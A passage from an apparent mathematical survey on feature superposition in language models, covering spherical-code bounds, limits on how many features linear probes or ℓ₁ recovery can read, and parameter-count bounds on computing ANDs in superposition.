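| 1/32 = 0.031 | Delsarte–Goethals | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 22 |
| 1/16 = 0.063 | BCH dual, degree 5 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 16,000 |
| 1/16 = 0.063 | Delsarte–Goethals | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 16,000 |
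| 3/32 = 0.094 | BCH dual, degree 7 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁸ |
| 1/8 = 0.125 | BCH dual, degree 9 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5/32 = 0.156 | BCH dual, degree 11 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

At n = 4,096, the structured sets lose their advantage over greedy choice at a tolerance between 1/8 and 5/32, or about nine or ten standard deviations of a random cosine. With t odd powers of x, the BCH construction gives nᵗ vectors at a cosine of (2t − 2)/√n, so the count is a power of n for any fixed t. The greedy guarantee grows exponentially with n at a fixed tolerance, and eventually overtakes the BCH count. At n = 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1, the largest count in the table is 2.8 × 10¹⁴, about 40,000 times the greedy guarantee of 7.1 billion.

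### An exponent is not a bound

The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent at a tolerance of 0.1 is 0.0176 nats per dimension. For 4,096 dimensions, this gives 72 nats, and e⁷² is about 2 × 10³¹. This calculation does not establish the largest number of directions that fit. If it did, the improvement of August 2026 would lower that number by about 2.5%.

At a tolerance of 1/64, the same calculation gives e^2.7, or about 15 directions. But even a perpendicular basis has 4,096, and the Kerdock set has 8,392,704 at that tolerance. At 1/32, the calculation gives about 11,000, while a set of 17 billion directions exists. As upper bounds, these figures would be too low by factors of more than 500,000 at 1/64 and 1.5 million at 1/32.

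This is consistent with the theorem, which only requires that, for a fixed tolerance, the logarithm of the count divided by n not stay above the exponent as n grows. A factor such as n² adds (2 ln n)/n to that ratio, and this tends to zero. But at n = 4,096, n² is about 17 million. When the tolerance is near 1/√n, the exponential part of the bound is close to 1, so factors like n² account for almost the whole count.

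They still matter at a tolerance of 0.1, where the exponential part is enormous. The theorem's polynomials need a large enough root, and the asymptotic formula suggests that a degree of about 10 would be enough. The exact calculation at n = 4,096 needs j = 16, which raises the upper bound from 10³¹ to 3 × 10⁴⁴. The true maximum might well be below 10³¹, but the exponent doesn't prove it. The exponents in lower bounds need similar care, since Shannon's gives 870 million at this width and tolerance, about an eighth of what greedy choice guarantees.

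Bounds that hold at the exact n and ε, like those in the first table, are therefore safer for comparisons with real models. *Linear Programming Bounds* (2019) makes the related observation that the Kerdock codes, which are binary, come very close to certain finite bounds even at small lengths.

### What numerical optimization finds

Tables of good spherical codes stop at about 32 dimensions, and theorems such as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma are of little use below several thousand. Luisto wrote the survey because model widths fall between these ranges. Luisto generated sets of up to 8,000 vectors in 32 to 2,048 dimensions and recorded the largest absolute cosine in each set.

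One method draws random unit vectors, and another projects a perpendicular basis from a larger space onto a random subspace. In both cases Luisto generated twice as many vectors as needed and discarded half to lower the largest cosine. The third method treats the vectors and their negatives as particles that repel one another. It assigns each pair an energy of 1/dᵖ, where d is the distance between them, and repeatedly moves the vectors to reduce the total energy. A larger p penalizes the closest pairs more heavily. Convergence improved as p increased to about 16 and then got worse, probably because of rounding errors. Minimizing the largest cosine directly was not very effective.

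The best set of 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions had a largest cosine of 0.082. By comparison, a single random draw can be expected to produce only about 19 vectors with no pair exceeding a tolerance of 0.1. Luisto concludes that 768 dimensions can hold ten times that many directions at a tolerance of about 0.1, and puts the achievable range at 10³ to 10⁵.

Luisto also suggests that similar results from different methods might be weak evidence that the results are near a mathematical limit. Three of the dimensions in the experiments are powers of 4, so we can compare the results with Kerdock sets.

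| Dimension | Kerdock set | Its largest cosine | Luisto's best results near that cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,112 | 0.125 | 100 vectors at 0.110, 200 at 0.150 |
| 256 | 33,024 | 0.0625 | 400 vectors at 0.056, 600 at 0.071 |
| 1,024 | 525,312 | 0.03125 | 1,500 vectors at 0.032 |

In 1,024 dimensions, the Kerdock set has 350 times as many vectors as the optimized set, and its largest cosine is slightly smaller. The agreement among the numerical methods was therefore evidence only of what those methods can find, since an optimizer that moves vectors a little at a time from a random start can easily miss a highly symmetric arrangement. Luisto's results are still a useful guide to what a simple search can find, and training a network is also a gradual search, although with a different objective.

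### Ten thousand vectors in 100 dimensions

Many people first encountered the idea of almost-orthogonal features in a 2024 video by Grant Sanderson of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. The written version is *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024). In a demonstration, Sanderson started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and used an optimizer to try to move each pair closer to perpendicular. The resulting plot appeared to show every pair at an angle between 89° and 91°.

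By the earlier rank argument, the maximum for that range is 102 vectors. The written version attributes the mistake to the cost function, which barely penalized pairs that were almost parallel. Some pairs therefore ended up with cosines near ±1, where they were hard to see at the edges of the plot. Sanderson and Sun describe these as "a few pairs", but there must have been many. By the Welch bound, the average squared cosine of 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions is at least 0.0099. A pair within 1° of perpendicular has a squared cosine of at most 0.0003, so even if every pair outside that range had a cosine of ±1, there would have to be about 480,000 of them among the 50 million pairs.

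No better optimizer could have come close to keeping every pair within 1° of perpendicular. The bound n(n + 2)(1 − ε²)/(3 − (n + 2)ε²) stays below 10,000 until ε reaches 0.14, so any 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions include a pair at least 8° from perpendicular. If we accept 14.5° instead of 1°, 10,000 vectors fit easily. The Delsarte–Goethals construction puts 65,536 vectors into 64 dimensions with cosines of at most ¼.

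The correction also quotes several estimates from a viewer, Nick Yoder, including that for angles between 89° and 91°, "things don't get interesting until dimensions > 250,000". But even greedy choice gives more vectors than a perpendicular basis from about 61,000 dimensions, and the Kerdock set has 8.4 million vectors within this range of angles in 4,096 dimensions.

Yoder's estimates for 85° hold up much better. They put the number of vectors that fit in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions at well over 40 billion, and probably more than 10¹⁷. A single random draw can produce about 70 billion, and greedy choice guarantees 2.7 × 10²¹. For 116,000 dimensions, Yoder gives more than 10¹⁶⁰, and greedy choice guarantees about 10¹⁹³. The video's general claim, that the number grows exponentially with dimension for a fixed range of angles, is correct. Its example failed because 1° is only about a sixth of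 the typical deviation from 90° between random directions in 100 dimensions.

### Is random placement already close to optimal?

Some people who study superposition also claim that random directions are already nearly as good as the best possible arrangement. The usual argument considers each vector's closest neighbor, the one with the largest absolute cosine. Among N random directions in n dimensions, that cosine is typically about √(2 ln N/n). To leading order, this is also the cosine of the angle at which N spherical caps could cover the sphere.

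The error in the second half of the argument is to treat a guarantee as a limit. The covering calculation gives the number of vectors that greedy choice is certain to achieve. A cleverer arrangement might fit more, and the upper bounds limit how many.

With 17 billion directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.0299 or more. The Delsarte–Goethals set comes within 5% of this limit, with no pair above 0.031. If the directions are random, a typical one has a closest neighbor at a cosine of about 0.10 (6° from perpendicular), more than three times the limit.

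The claim becomes more reasonable as the number of directions grows. With 2.8 × 10¹⁴ randomly placed directions in the same space, a direction's closest neighbor is typically at about 0.12, compared with a maximum of 0.094 for the BCH set. Beyond about 10²², none of the constructions above improves on greedy choice. At a fixed tolerance and in the limit of large n, no known sets have a better exponent than greedy choice. The upper bound does not rule out such sets, so whether random placement is asymptotically near-optimal is still open.

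## Reading features out: how many can be active at once

A million nearly perpendicular directions fit into 4,096 dimensions, but if all the features were active at once, the 4,096 numbers in their sum would not be enough to recover a million strengths. How many can be active together depends on the method of reading, the error we accept, and whether the method has to work for every combination of features or only for most. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the methods below handle from 4 to about 420 active features.

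### What a probe measures

The activations are a = x₁d₁ + … + x_N d_N, where at most k of the strengths are non-zero and all of them lie between −1 and 1. The probe bᵢ for feature i gives the reading

bᵢ·a = xᵢ(bᵢ·dᵢ) + Σ xⱼ(bᵢ·dⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active features j. We scale each probe so that bᵢ·dᵢ = 1. The first term is then the strength we want to know, and the sum is the interference. An inactive feature receives interference from k others and an active one from k − 1. As Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, rescaling the activations multiplies the strength and the interference by the same factor, so it doesn't make the features any easier to tell apart.

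If each feature is either on (strength 1) or off (strength 0), a readout error below η = ½ is small enough, because a threshold at ½ then separates the two cases. Reading a strength to within 0.1 is much harder. The examples below use η = ½ unless otherwise noted.

### When every combination has to work

Suppose each feature's probe is its own direction and the set has coherence ε. Each of the k terms in the interference is at most ε in absolute value, so the interference is at most kε, which is within η if ε ≤ η/k. For features that are on or off, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) prove in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* that a threshold at ½ reads every set of up to k features correctly if the coherence is below 1/(2k). They study a brain-inspired style of computing that stores a set of symbols as the sum of their vectors, so recovering the symbols is the same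 problem as reading out features.

Random sign vectors reach a tolerance of η/k once n is about 4k² ln N/η², by the bound of exp(nε²/4) derived earlier. A dimension of order k² ln N is therefore enough for linear probes to read every combination of k features, which is the easier half of a theorem that Garg and colleagues first circulated in February 2026. Choosing the vectors greedily halves the constant, but a million features with k = 37 still need about 151,000 dimensions.

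In 4,096 dimensions, a million random directions have a coherence of about 0.11, which guarantees correct readings only when at most four features are active. The Kerdock set has 8.4 million directions with a coherence of 1/64, so 31 active features produce an interference of at most 31/64, just under ½. To guarantee correct readings with 37 active features, the coherence would have to be below 1/74. That is smaller than 1/√n, so the Welch bound applies and allows at most about 16,000 features, compared with over 8 million when 31 are active.

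Low coherence is sufficient but not necessary, since a few larger cosines are harmless if they never add up on the same probe. Allowing them hardly helps at this size, though. Let T be the sum of the k largest absolute values of bᵢ·dⱼ for one probe, which is the worst interference it can receive. Each remaining value is at most T/k, so the sum of squares for that probe is at most T² + N(T/k)². The rank inequality, which also covers separate probes, implies that with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, some probe has an average squared value of at least 0.000243. For k = 33, this makes T at least 0.514. So no choice of directions and probes lets us read every combination of 33 features to within ½, and the Kerdock set's 31 is at most one short of the maximum.

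### Why the dimension must grow almost like k²

The harder half of the theorem is a lower bound on n. For a fixed η, linear probes can read every combination of k features only if n is at least of order (k²/ln k)·ln(N/k). Garg and colleagues argue by contradiction, but the proof is easier to follow if we assume that the probes work and derive the bound from that.

1. We put the numbers bᵢ·dⱼ in a table with 1s on the diagonal. Its rank is at most n. We call an off-diagonal entry large if its absolute value exceeds η/k. If some probe had 2k large entries, at least k of them would have the same sign. With exactly those k features active at strength 1, the interference would exceed η. Every probe therefore has fewer than 2k large entries.
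2. We draw a point for each feature and join two points if the probe of either one has a large entry for the other. This graph has fewer than 2kN edges, so a point has fewer than 4k neighbors on average. By Turán's theorem, which relates the number of edges in a graph to the size of its largest unconnected set, at least N/(4k + 1) of the points have no edges between them.
3. We keep only those features. In their smaller table, every off-diagonal entry is at most η/k in absolute value, and the rank is still at most n. Alon's theorem, with η/k as the tolerance, now shows that n is at least a constant times (k²/ln k)·ln(N/k).

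The second step is necessary because Alon's theorem, applied to the whole table, guarantees only one large entry. A single entry slightly above η/k is harmless, but k of them acting on one probe are not. The proof also requires N to be larger than 5k³/η², so that the tolerance falls in the range that Alon's theorem covers.

The theorem describes how the dimension grows, but its constant is too small to give a useful bound at realistic sizes. With the constant 1/87 from the earlier proof of Alon's theorem, it requires only about 130 dimensions for a million features with k = 37. Calculating directly with the rank inequality gives a much stronger bound here.

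The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about ln k. If N is a fixed power of k, the lower bound has the right order, because Kerdock sets allow any k of about 8k⁴ features to be read out in roughly 4k² dimensions, without a logarithmic factor. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) find the same difference between structured and random directions. In the worst case, random directions with normally distributed coordinates allow k of order √(n/ln N), whereas equiangular sets that meet the Welch bound allow order √n. For the equiangular sets with more than n + 1 vectors, they also determine the exact largest k from the coherence. Their proof shows that at most one vector in such a set has mostly same-sign cosines, so the cosines can't be arranged to cancel for every probe.

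### Adding a bias and an activation function

After taking an inner product, a neuron adds a constant, the bias, and applies a function such as the ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that the bias and the function don't change the order of the lower bound when each feature is either on or off and every combination has to work.

Suppose feature i counts as active when its reading exceeds a threshold tᵢ, which can differ between features. With no features active, the reading is 0, so tᵢ can't be negative. With only feature i active, the reading is 1, so tᵢ must be below 1. Suppose the probe had 2k entries larger than 2/k in absolute value. At least k of them have the same sign. If they are positive, activating those k features gives a reading above 2, so feature i counts as active although it is off. If they are negative, activating feature i together with k − 1 of them gives a reading below 1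 − 2(k − 1)/k, which is zero or less for k of at least 2, so feature i counts as inactive although it is on. Every probe therefore has fewer than 2k such entries, and the rest of the proof still holds. The published proof uses 1/k as the cutoff and works out only the positive case. Doubling the cutoff covers both cases and changes only the constant. An increasing activation function preserves the order of the readings, so it can't separate cases that a threshold couldn't.

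An activation function can still help by a constant factor. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two features in a single dimension, one with direction +1 and the other −1. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other. A pair of ReLUs, one for each sign, makes a mistake only when both features are active and cancel out. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear reading explains 50%, however rare the features are. A mediocre score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the feature.

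Opposite pairs are worth using even at fairly high activation rates. In *Random Superposition*, Edmonds (2024) compares storing two features as an opposite pair with storing one and ignoring the other. If each feature is active with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p² for the pair and p for the single feature, so the pair is better whenever p is below ½.

### When most combinations are enough

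The interference reaches kε only if all k active features shift a reading in the same direction. If the feature directions are random and which features are active doesn't depend on them, the contributions mostly cancel. The cosines with a fixed probe are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the interference from k features at strength 1 has a standard deviation of √(k/n). This is 0.095 for k = 37 and n = 4,096. With a threshold at ½, an error would then require interference of at least 5.3 standard deviations.

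Edmonds describes the same contrast, with a worst-case error of kε and a typical error of order ε√k, where ε is the largest cosine in the set. Using the largest cosine overstates the typical error. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is about seven times the typical one.

To cover all N readings at once, Vompa combines Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound, as in the earlier proof for random signs. A single reading is off by more than η with probability at most 2 exp(−nη²/(2k)). So for any fixed set of k active features, all the readings are within η with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

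n ≥ (2k/η²) ln(2N/δ).

If we set η = ½ and ignore the 2/δ inside the logarithm, this becomes k ≤ n/(8 ln N), the same limit as in the forum post's rough calculation. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it gives k = 37. If we keep the 2/δ and require a failure probability of at most 1%, the guarantee covers 26 active features.

Hoeffding's inequality, like the greedy bound, is pessimistic. At k = 37, the exact probability that at least one of the million readings falls on the wrong side of ½ is about 7%. Nearly all of that risk comes from false positives, because there are 999,963 inactive features and only 37 active ones. Vompa compared a similar calculation with simulations of up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. The predicted failure rate closely matched the observed rate when failures were rare.

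The limit k depends only weakly on the total number of features, N. Squaring N doubles ln N and halves k, so with 10¹² features the limit would still be 18. The width matters much more. With a million features, k is about 7 in 768 dimensions and 111 in 12,288. The worst-case limit on linear probes grows only as √n/2, so it is at most 55 in 12,288 dimensions. The two limits are close in 4,096 dimensions only by coincidence.

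The limit k on how many features can be active at once is proportional to η², so it falls quickly as the readings have to be more accurate. Reading every strength to within 0.1 instead of 0.5 reduces the limit by a factor of 25, from 37 active features to one. A model that only has to detect which features are present can therefore have far more of them active at once than a model that has to compare their strengths.

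### A better threshold

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the factor of 8 is exact to leading order for a threshold of ½. The result is for directions with independent, normally distributed coordinates and a randomly chosen active set. As k and N/k grow, the probability that every reading is correct approaches 1 if n stays a fixed percentage above 8k ln(N − k) and approaches 0 if n stays a fixed percentage below it.

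But ½ is not the best place for the threshold. The largest interference among N − k inactive features is usually greater than the largest among k active ones, simply because there are more of them, so we should move the threshold up. With the best common threshold, the required dimension falls to

2k(√(ln k) + √(ln(N − k)))².

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 62 active features instead of 37, with a threshold near 0.65. The formula is accurate only to leading order, and by direct calculation the chance of at least one wrong reading at k = 62 is about one in five. When N is enormous compared with k, the number of dimensions required approaches 2k ln N, a quarter of the number required with a threshold of ½.

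### What counts as typical

There are about 10¹⁷⁹ ways to choose 37 active features out of a million. A threshold at ½ misreads at least one feature in 7% of these combinations, on average over random directions, so a huge number of combinations still fail. The guarantee is useful only if the combinations that occur in practice are not unusually likely to fail.

Vompa fixes the active set and makes the directions random, whereas Ivanitskiy and colleagues fix the directions and let each feature be active independently with the same probability. If the coherence is low and the directions are spread almost evenly over the space, a ReLU with a suitable bias then identifies the active features with high probability, as long as their expected number is at most of order n/ln N.

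Neither assumption describes language very well. Features occur together in patterns, and training adjusts the directions to those patterns. Vompa suggests that "Christmas" and "December" might have similar directions. On ordinary text their interference helps, because each raises the reading of the other when both are present. But a text about Christmas in July would also raise the reading for December. Li and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the directions and activates the features that align best with one probe. The interference then grows in proportion to k instead of √k, as in the worst case. A trained network lies somewhere between these situations, and we can't determine where from the formulas alone.

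### Recovering the features jointly

Other active features add noise to a probe's reading, so subtracting a feature we have already found makes the rest easier to read. In the earlier example with three directions spaced 120° apart in the plane, suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. Each feature's probe reads only 0.5. We take 0.5 as a first estimate for feature 1 and subtract 0.5d₁ from the activations. The probe for feature 2 now reads 0.75, so we subtract 0.75d₂. The probe for feature 1 then reads another 0.375. If we continue, the amounts for feature 1 are 0.5, 0.375, 0.094 and so on, and those for feature 2 are 0.75, 0.188 and so on. Each series adds up to 1, the feature's true strength.

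This procedure is a form of matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the feature with the largest reading and subtracts its contribution. Another method, ℓ₁ minimization, finds the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activations. In the plane, the three directions add up to zero, so the possible lists are (1, 1, 0) plus any multiple of (1, 1, 1). If strengths can't be negative, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest sum, so the method gives the right answer.

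No method can read three features out of a plane if all three can be active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon pink then end up at the same point of the plane. The ambiguity disappears if we know that at most two of the three primary colors are present.

Compressed sensing extends this to high dimensions. In the mid-2000s, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho showed that for a suitable set of N directions, a dimension of order k ln(N/k) is enough for ℓ₁ minimization to recover every combination of k features exactly, including their strengths. This dimension grows roughly like k, so when linear probes need one that grows almost like k², the difference comes from reading the features linearly, not from storing them as a sum of directions. Garg and colleagues therefore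 treat linear representation and linear accessibility as two separate hypotheses about language models.

For most combinations of non-negative strengths, Li and colleagues quote a sharper result by Donoho and Jared Tanner, in which n is about 2k ln(N/k) to leading order. At our running size, this gives k ≈ 246. The full formula, which keeps the smaller terms, gives about 420. Both numbers assume that the activations contain only the k features. The Lasso, a related method that tolerates some noise, needs about 2k ln(N − k) dimensions, which gives k ≈ 148.

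The table collects the results for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

| Method of reading | Directions | Which combinations | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at ½, guaranteed by coherence | random | all | 4 |
| Threshold at ½, guaranteed by coherence | Kerdock set | all | 31 |
| Threshold at ½ | random | about 93% | 37 |
| Best common threshold | random | about 80% | 62 |
| ℓ₁ minimization, no noise | random | most | about 420 |

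Information limits alone would allow much larger values of k. Edmonds counts the bits needed to identify the active set, which come to about 594 for 37 features out of a million, or one bit for every seven coordinates.

### Could a network read features this way?

ℓ₁ minimization is a search over all the features at once, and a single layer of neurons can't carry it out. A stack of layers might approximate it. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement an iterative algorithm of this kind, and infers that language models could store features more densely than linear probes can read. Sparse autoencoders would then miss some of them, because a standard sparse autoencoder estimates all its features in one step, with a linear map followed by a simple non-linear function. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

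Vompa also trained sparse autoencoders with iterative encoders on one layer of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using simple children's stories as text. Each autoencoder could use 32 features per token. Replacing the model's activations with a standard autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, compared with 0.041 for matching pursuit. A second iterative method, which re-estimates all the feature strengths at each step and keeps the 32 largest, raised the loss by 0.098 with four iterations and by 0.132 with sixteen. On an image model, both iterative methods beat the standard one. Joint recovery can therefore describe activations better, but the benefit depends on the algorithm. A better description also isn't evidence that the model itself reads its features jointly.

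### Directions and probes

Linear reading needs directions that are almost perpendicular to the other features' probes, not to one another. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature in the plane. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are only 53° apart. The probe (1, −0.75) reads 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) reads 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy", so both features can be read exactly, whatever their strengths.

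With more features than dimensions, exact readings are impossible, but the directions can be even closer together. We start with almost perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, c_N and add two extra dimensions, with unit vectors u and w that are perpendicular to each other and to all the cᵢ. Feature i gets the direction cᵢ + 3u and the probe cᵢ + 3w. Multiplying these out, the reading of feature j by probe i is cᵢ·cⱼ, exactly as if we had used the original vectors. Yet the cosine between any two feature directions is now about 0.9, so all of them lie within roughly 26° of one another. Each feature's probe, meanwhile, is 84° away from its own direction. (Garg and colleagues use a u and a w that are only almost perpendicular to the other vectors, which avoids the extra dimensions but increases the interference.)

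This is why they had to prove their lower bound using the table of readings. A proof that any large enough set of directions includes some similar pairs would not show that linear reading fails. The distinction between probes and directions also applies to sparse autoencoders, which have one vector for detecting each feature and another for adding it to the reconstruction. The two often differ, and researchers have wondered which is the feature's true direction. In this framework, the detecting vector is the probe and the other is the direction, and they need not match.

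If we limit the lengths of the vectors, very accurate readings again require feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. Suppose no direction or probe is longer than 1 and every reading is accurate to within η = 0.01. The inner product of a feature's direction with its own probe must be at least 0.99, so the angle between them is at most 8.1°. Every other feature's direction is within 0.6° of perpendicular to that probe, so any two feature directions must be at least 81° apart. At η = 0.1, the same argument guarantees only 57°, so the directions have to be close to perpendicular only when the readings are very accurate.

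Long activation vectors also make readings more sensitive to errors in the probes. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) points out that the next layer of a network may not have learned the ideal probes. If a learned probe differs from the ideal one by a vector of length h, the reading changes by at most h times the length of the activation vector. With 37 active features in almost perpendicular directions, that length is about √37, or 6.1, so an h of 0.01 changes a reading by at most about 0.06. In the construction with the shared component 3u, the 37 copies of 3u add up to give the activation vector a length of about 111. The same h could then change a reading by 1.1, which is more than the difference between a feature being on and off.

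## Computing with features: the limit set by parameters

To use a feature, a network needs weights that write the feature's direction into the residual stream when the feature is present, and weights in later layers that read it and combine it with other features. More than 10¹⁰ almost perpendicular directions fit in 4,096 dimensions, but existing models of that width have too few parameters to store them one by one.

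### Storing a list of directions

An explicit list of 10¹⁰ directions in 4,096 dimensions contains about 4 × 10¹³ numbers. LLaMA-1 7B and Mistral 7B, which have this width, have about 7 billion parameters each, so the list is nearly 6,000 times the size of either model. It is about 230 times the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The largest published sizes for language models are only a few trillion parameters.

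The vectors' coordinates don't have to be precise. Each coordinate of a sign vector takes one bit, so a 16-bit parameter could hold 16 coordinates. Even then, about 27 million random sign vectors would fill all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model.

This comparison doesn't prove a limit, because a network might not need an explicit list. Counting the functions that the network's parameters can specify gives a limit that holds however it stores its directions.

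### Counting networks

A network's architecture is the fixed layout of its layers and connections, and training changes only the parameters. P parameters of b bits each have 2^(Pb) possible settings, so one architecture can compute at most 2^(Pb) different functions. For it to have a setting for each of M different functions, Pb must be at least log₂ M.

Suppose a layer has to move m features to m new directions, and we want to be able to choose which feature goes where. There are m! possible assignments, so specifying one takes log₂ m! bits, which is about m(log₂ m − 1.44). A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers holds 268 million bits, so m can be at most about 12 million, whatever directions, probes or activation function we choose.

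Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that allowing mistakes doesn't help much. Suppose the layer may be wrong on a tenth of the inputs. We pick a collection of assignments in which any two differ on more than a fifth of the inputs. No network can be right on nine tenths of the inputs for two of these assignments at once, so each still needs its own setting. Choosing greedily gives at least (0.8m)! assignments, which raises the limit for our matrix to only about 15 million.

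Their main task is to compute ANDs. The AND of two features is a feature that is active exactly when both are, such as "about cooking and written in French". Given m features, the network has to compute a chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs. An architecture that can handle any such list needs at least on the order of m′ ln m′ bits of parameters. If it has a fixed number of n × n layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter, it needs at least on the order of √(m′ ln m′) neurons. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/ln n features, while n dimensions can represent exponentially many. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this gap that models probably face strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible.

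A realistic feed-forward layer with 4,096 inputs, 16,384 neurons and 4,096 outputs has 134 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one pair from a million features takes 39 bits, so the layer can compute at most about 55 million freely chosen ANDs. If it doesn't matter which output represents which AND, the limit rises to about 165 million.

When a network that computes ANDs is allowed some errors, the choice of test inputs matters. On most inputs, every AND on a short list is inactive, so a network that always outputs zero would nearly always be right. Adler and Shavit avoid this by counting errors only on inputs that activate exactly one of the listed pairs.

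Under the theorem, almost all functions in a large class need long descriptions, but a particular function may have a short one. A trained language model computes only one function, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Adler and Shavit respond that developers choose an architecture for its ability to compute many functions, before training determines which one it computes. They also sketch a possible proof for language models, based on training the same architecture on the same text shuffled in different ways. They do not attempt to show that different shufflings lead to substantially different functions, which the proof would require.

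### Computing ANDs with shared neurons

A single neuron can compute the AND of two on-or-off features, x and y. With a bias of −1, it outputs ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. If every AND has its own neuron, computing all the pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that when only a few features are active at once, far fewer neurons are enough to compute the AND of every pair, a task they call "universal AND". In their construction, each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it is positive only if at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of two features, we average the outputs of all the neurons that receive both.

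Suppose a layer has 40,000 neurons and each one receives each feature with probability 0.05. About 100 neurons then receive both A and B. If only A and B are active, all 100 output 1, so their average output is 1. If only A and C are active, the correct answer for A and B is 0, but about five of the 100 neurons also receive C and output 1, so the average is about 0.05. This interference doesn't depend on the number of inactive features. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows only like a power of ln m. But the proof uses the eighth power, which gives over a billion neurons for a million features, even before we account for the accuracy.

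That result assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem requires on the order of √m neurons, apart from logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3).)

Universal AND is a single fixed function, so the counting argument sets no limit on it. A suitable probe can read any AND from the layer, but the layer doesn't select any of them for further use. In Adler and Shavit's task, the network must select m′ of the ANDs and write each one into its own direction for the next layer, and its parameters must store that selection.

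In their construction, each input feature has a code, a random set of roughly ln m neurons that are all 1 when the feature is active. The network reads a feature by averaging over its code. For each AND on the list, we pick another random set of neurons, called an output channel, and send both input features, x and y, to every neuron in it. Each neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), and the average over the channel gives the AND, which the network then writes into a new code. The full list of m′ values never appears in the network, because we multiply the matrix that reads the features by the matrix that writes them beforehand, and the network uses only the n × n product.

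Features that occur in many ANDs cause a problem because their channels cover so many neurons that they overlap with the channels of other ANDs. Adler and Shavit call a feature heavy if it occurs in more than m′^(1/4) of the ANDs. Each heavy feature gets one random set of neurons for all its ANDs, and the network computes the AND of two heavy features in the neurons their sets share, much as in universal AND. Pairs with one heavy feature need a third method. The full construction uses on the order of √m′ ln m′ neurons, which is within a factor of √(ln m′) of the lower bound.

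It requires that at most two input features be active. For k active features, the paper gives an extra factor on the order of k·2ᵏ ln m. With 37 active features, k·2ᵏ alone is about 5 × 10¹².

### Keeping errors from growing over layers

A small reading error in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. If each layer tripled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would exceed ½ after four layers. A deep network therefore needs a way to remove errors as it goes.

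Adler and Shavit use the fact that every neuron in a code should be either 0 or 1. Two ReLU steps restore these values. The first computes y = ReLU(x − ¼), and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Together they turn any x up to ¼ into exactly 0 and any x from ¾ upwards into exactly 1, so no error remains as long as the interference at each neuron stays below ¼. The random choices in the construction occasionally fail, but we can test every pair of inputs beforehand and start again if any output is wrong. Once all the outputs are correct, any number of layers can be stacked without accumulating errors.

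Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. With few active features, this layer gives each feature a random set of about √n neurons, with a random sign for each neuron. It reads each feature, adds it to its neurons with the assigned signs, and then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. A few ReLUs can do the rounding, which works if the errors arriving at a neuron add up to less than ⅓.

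This condition limits the number of features. At n = 4,096, each feature has 64 neurons, so with 262,144 features each neuron receives 4,096. If every reading is too high or too low by 1/64 at random, the errors at a neuron typically add up to √4,096 × 1/64 = 1, which is too much to round away. The number of features therefore has to stay below about n^1.5, which is 262,144 here, and in practice well below it. In general, a network of width n can compute logical circuits with up to about n^1.5 gates per layer, apart from logarithmic factors, and fails on only a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. It needs two network layers for each circuit layer.

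Adler and Shavit get closer to n² because their codes are much shorter, so fewer features share each neuron. Most inactive features also share no neurons with any active feature, so their readings contain no error. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise treats n^1.5 as a limit of Hänni and colleagues' correction method, not of networks in general.

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) sketched a way to pack many small networks into one large network, but they miscalculated how errors spread. In their construction, the errors grow too much over multiple layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* changes the construction to fix this. The fix did not change the main conclusion that the number of small networks that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not on their number of neurons.

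### Where the bounds stand

The table leaves out constant factors.

| Result | Task | Neurons | Active features | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | any list of m′ ANDs | √(m′ ln m′) | holds even for 2 | allows errors on a fixed share of inputs below half |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | any list of m′ ANDs | √m′ ln m′ | at most 2 | none, at any depth |
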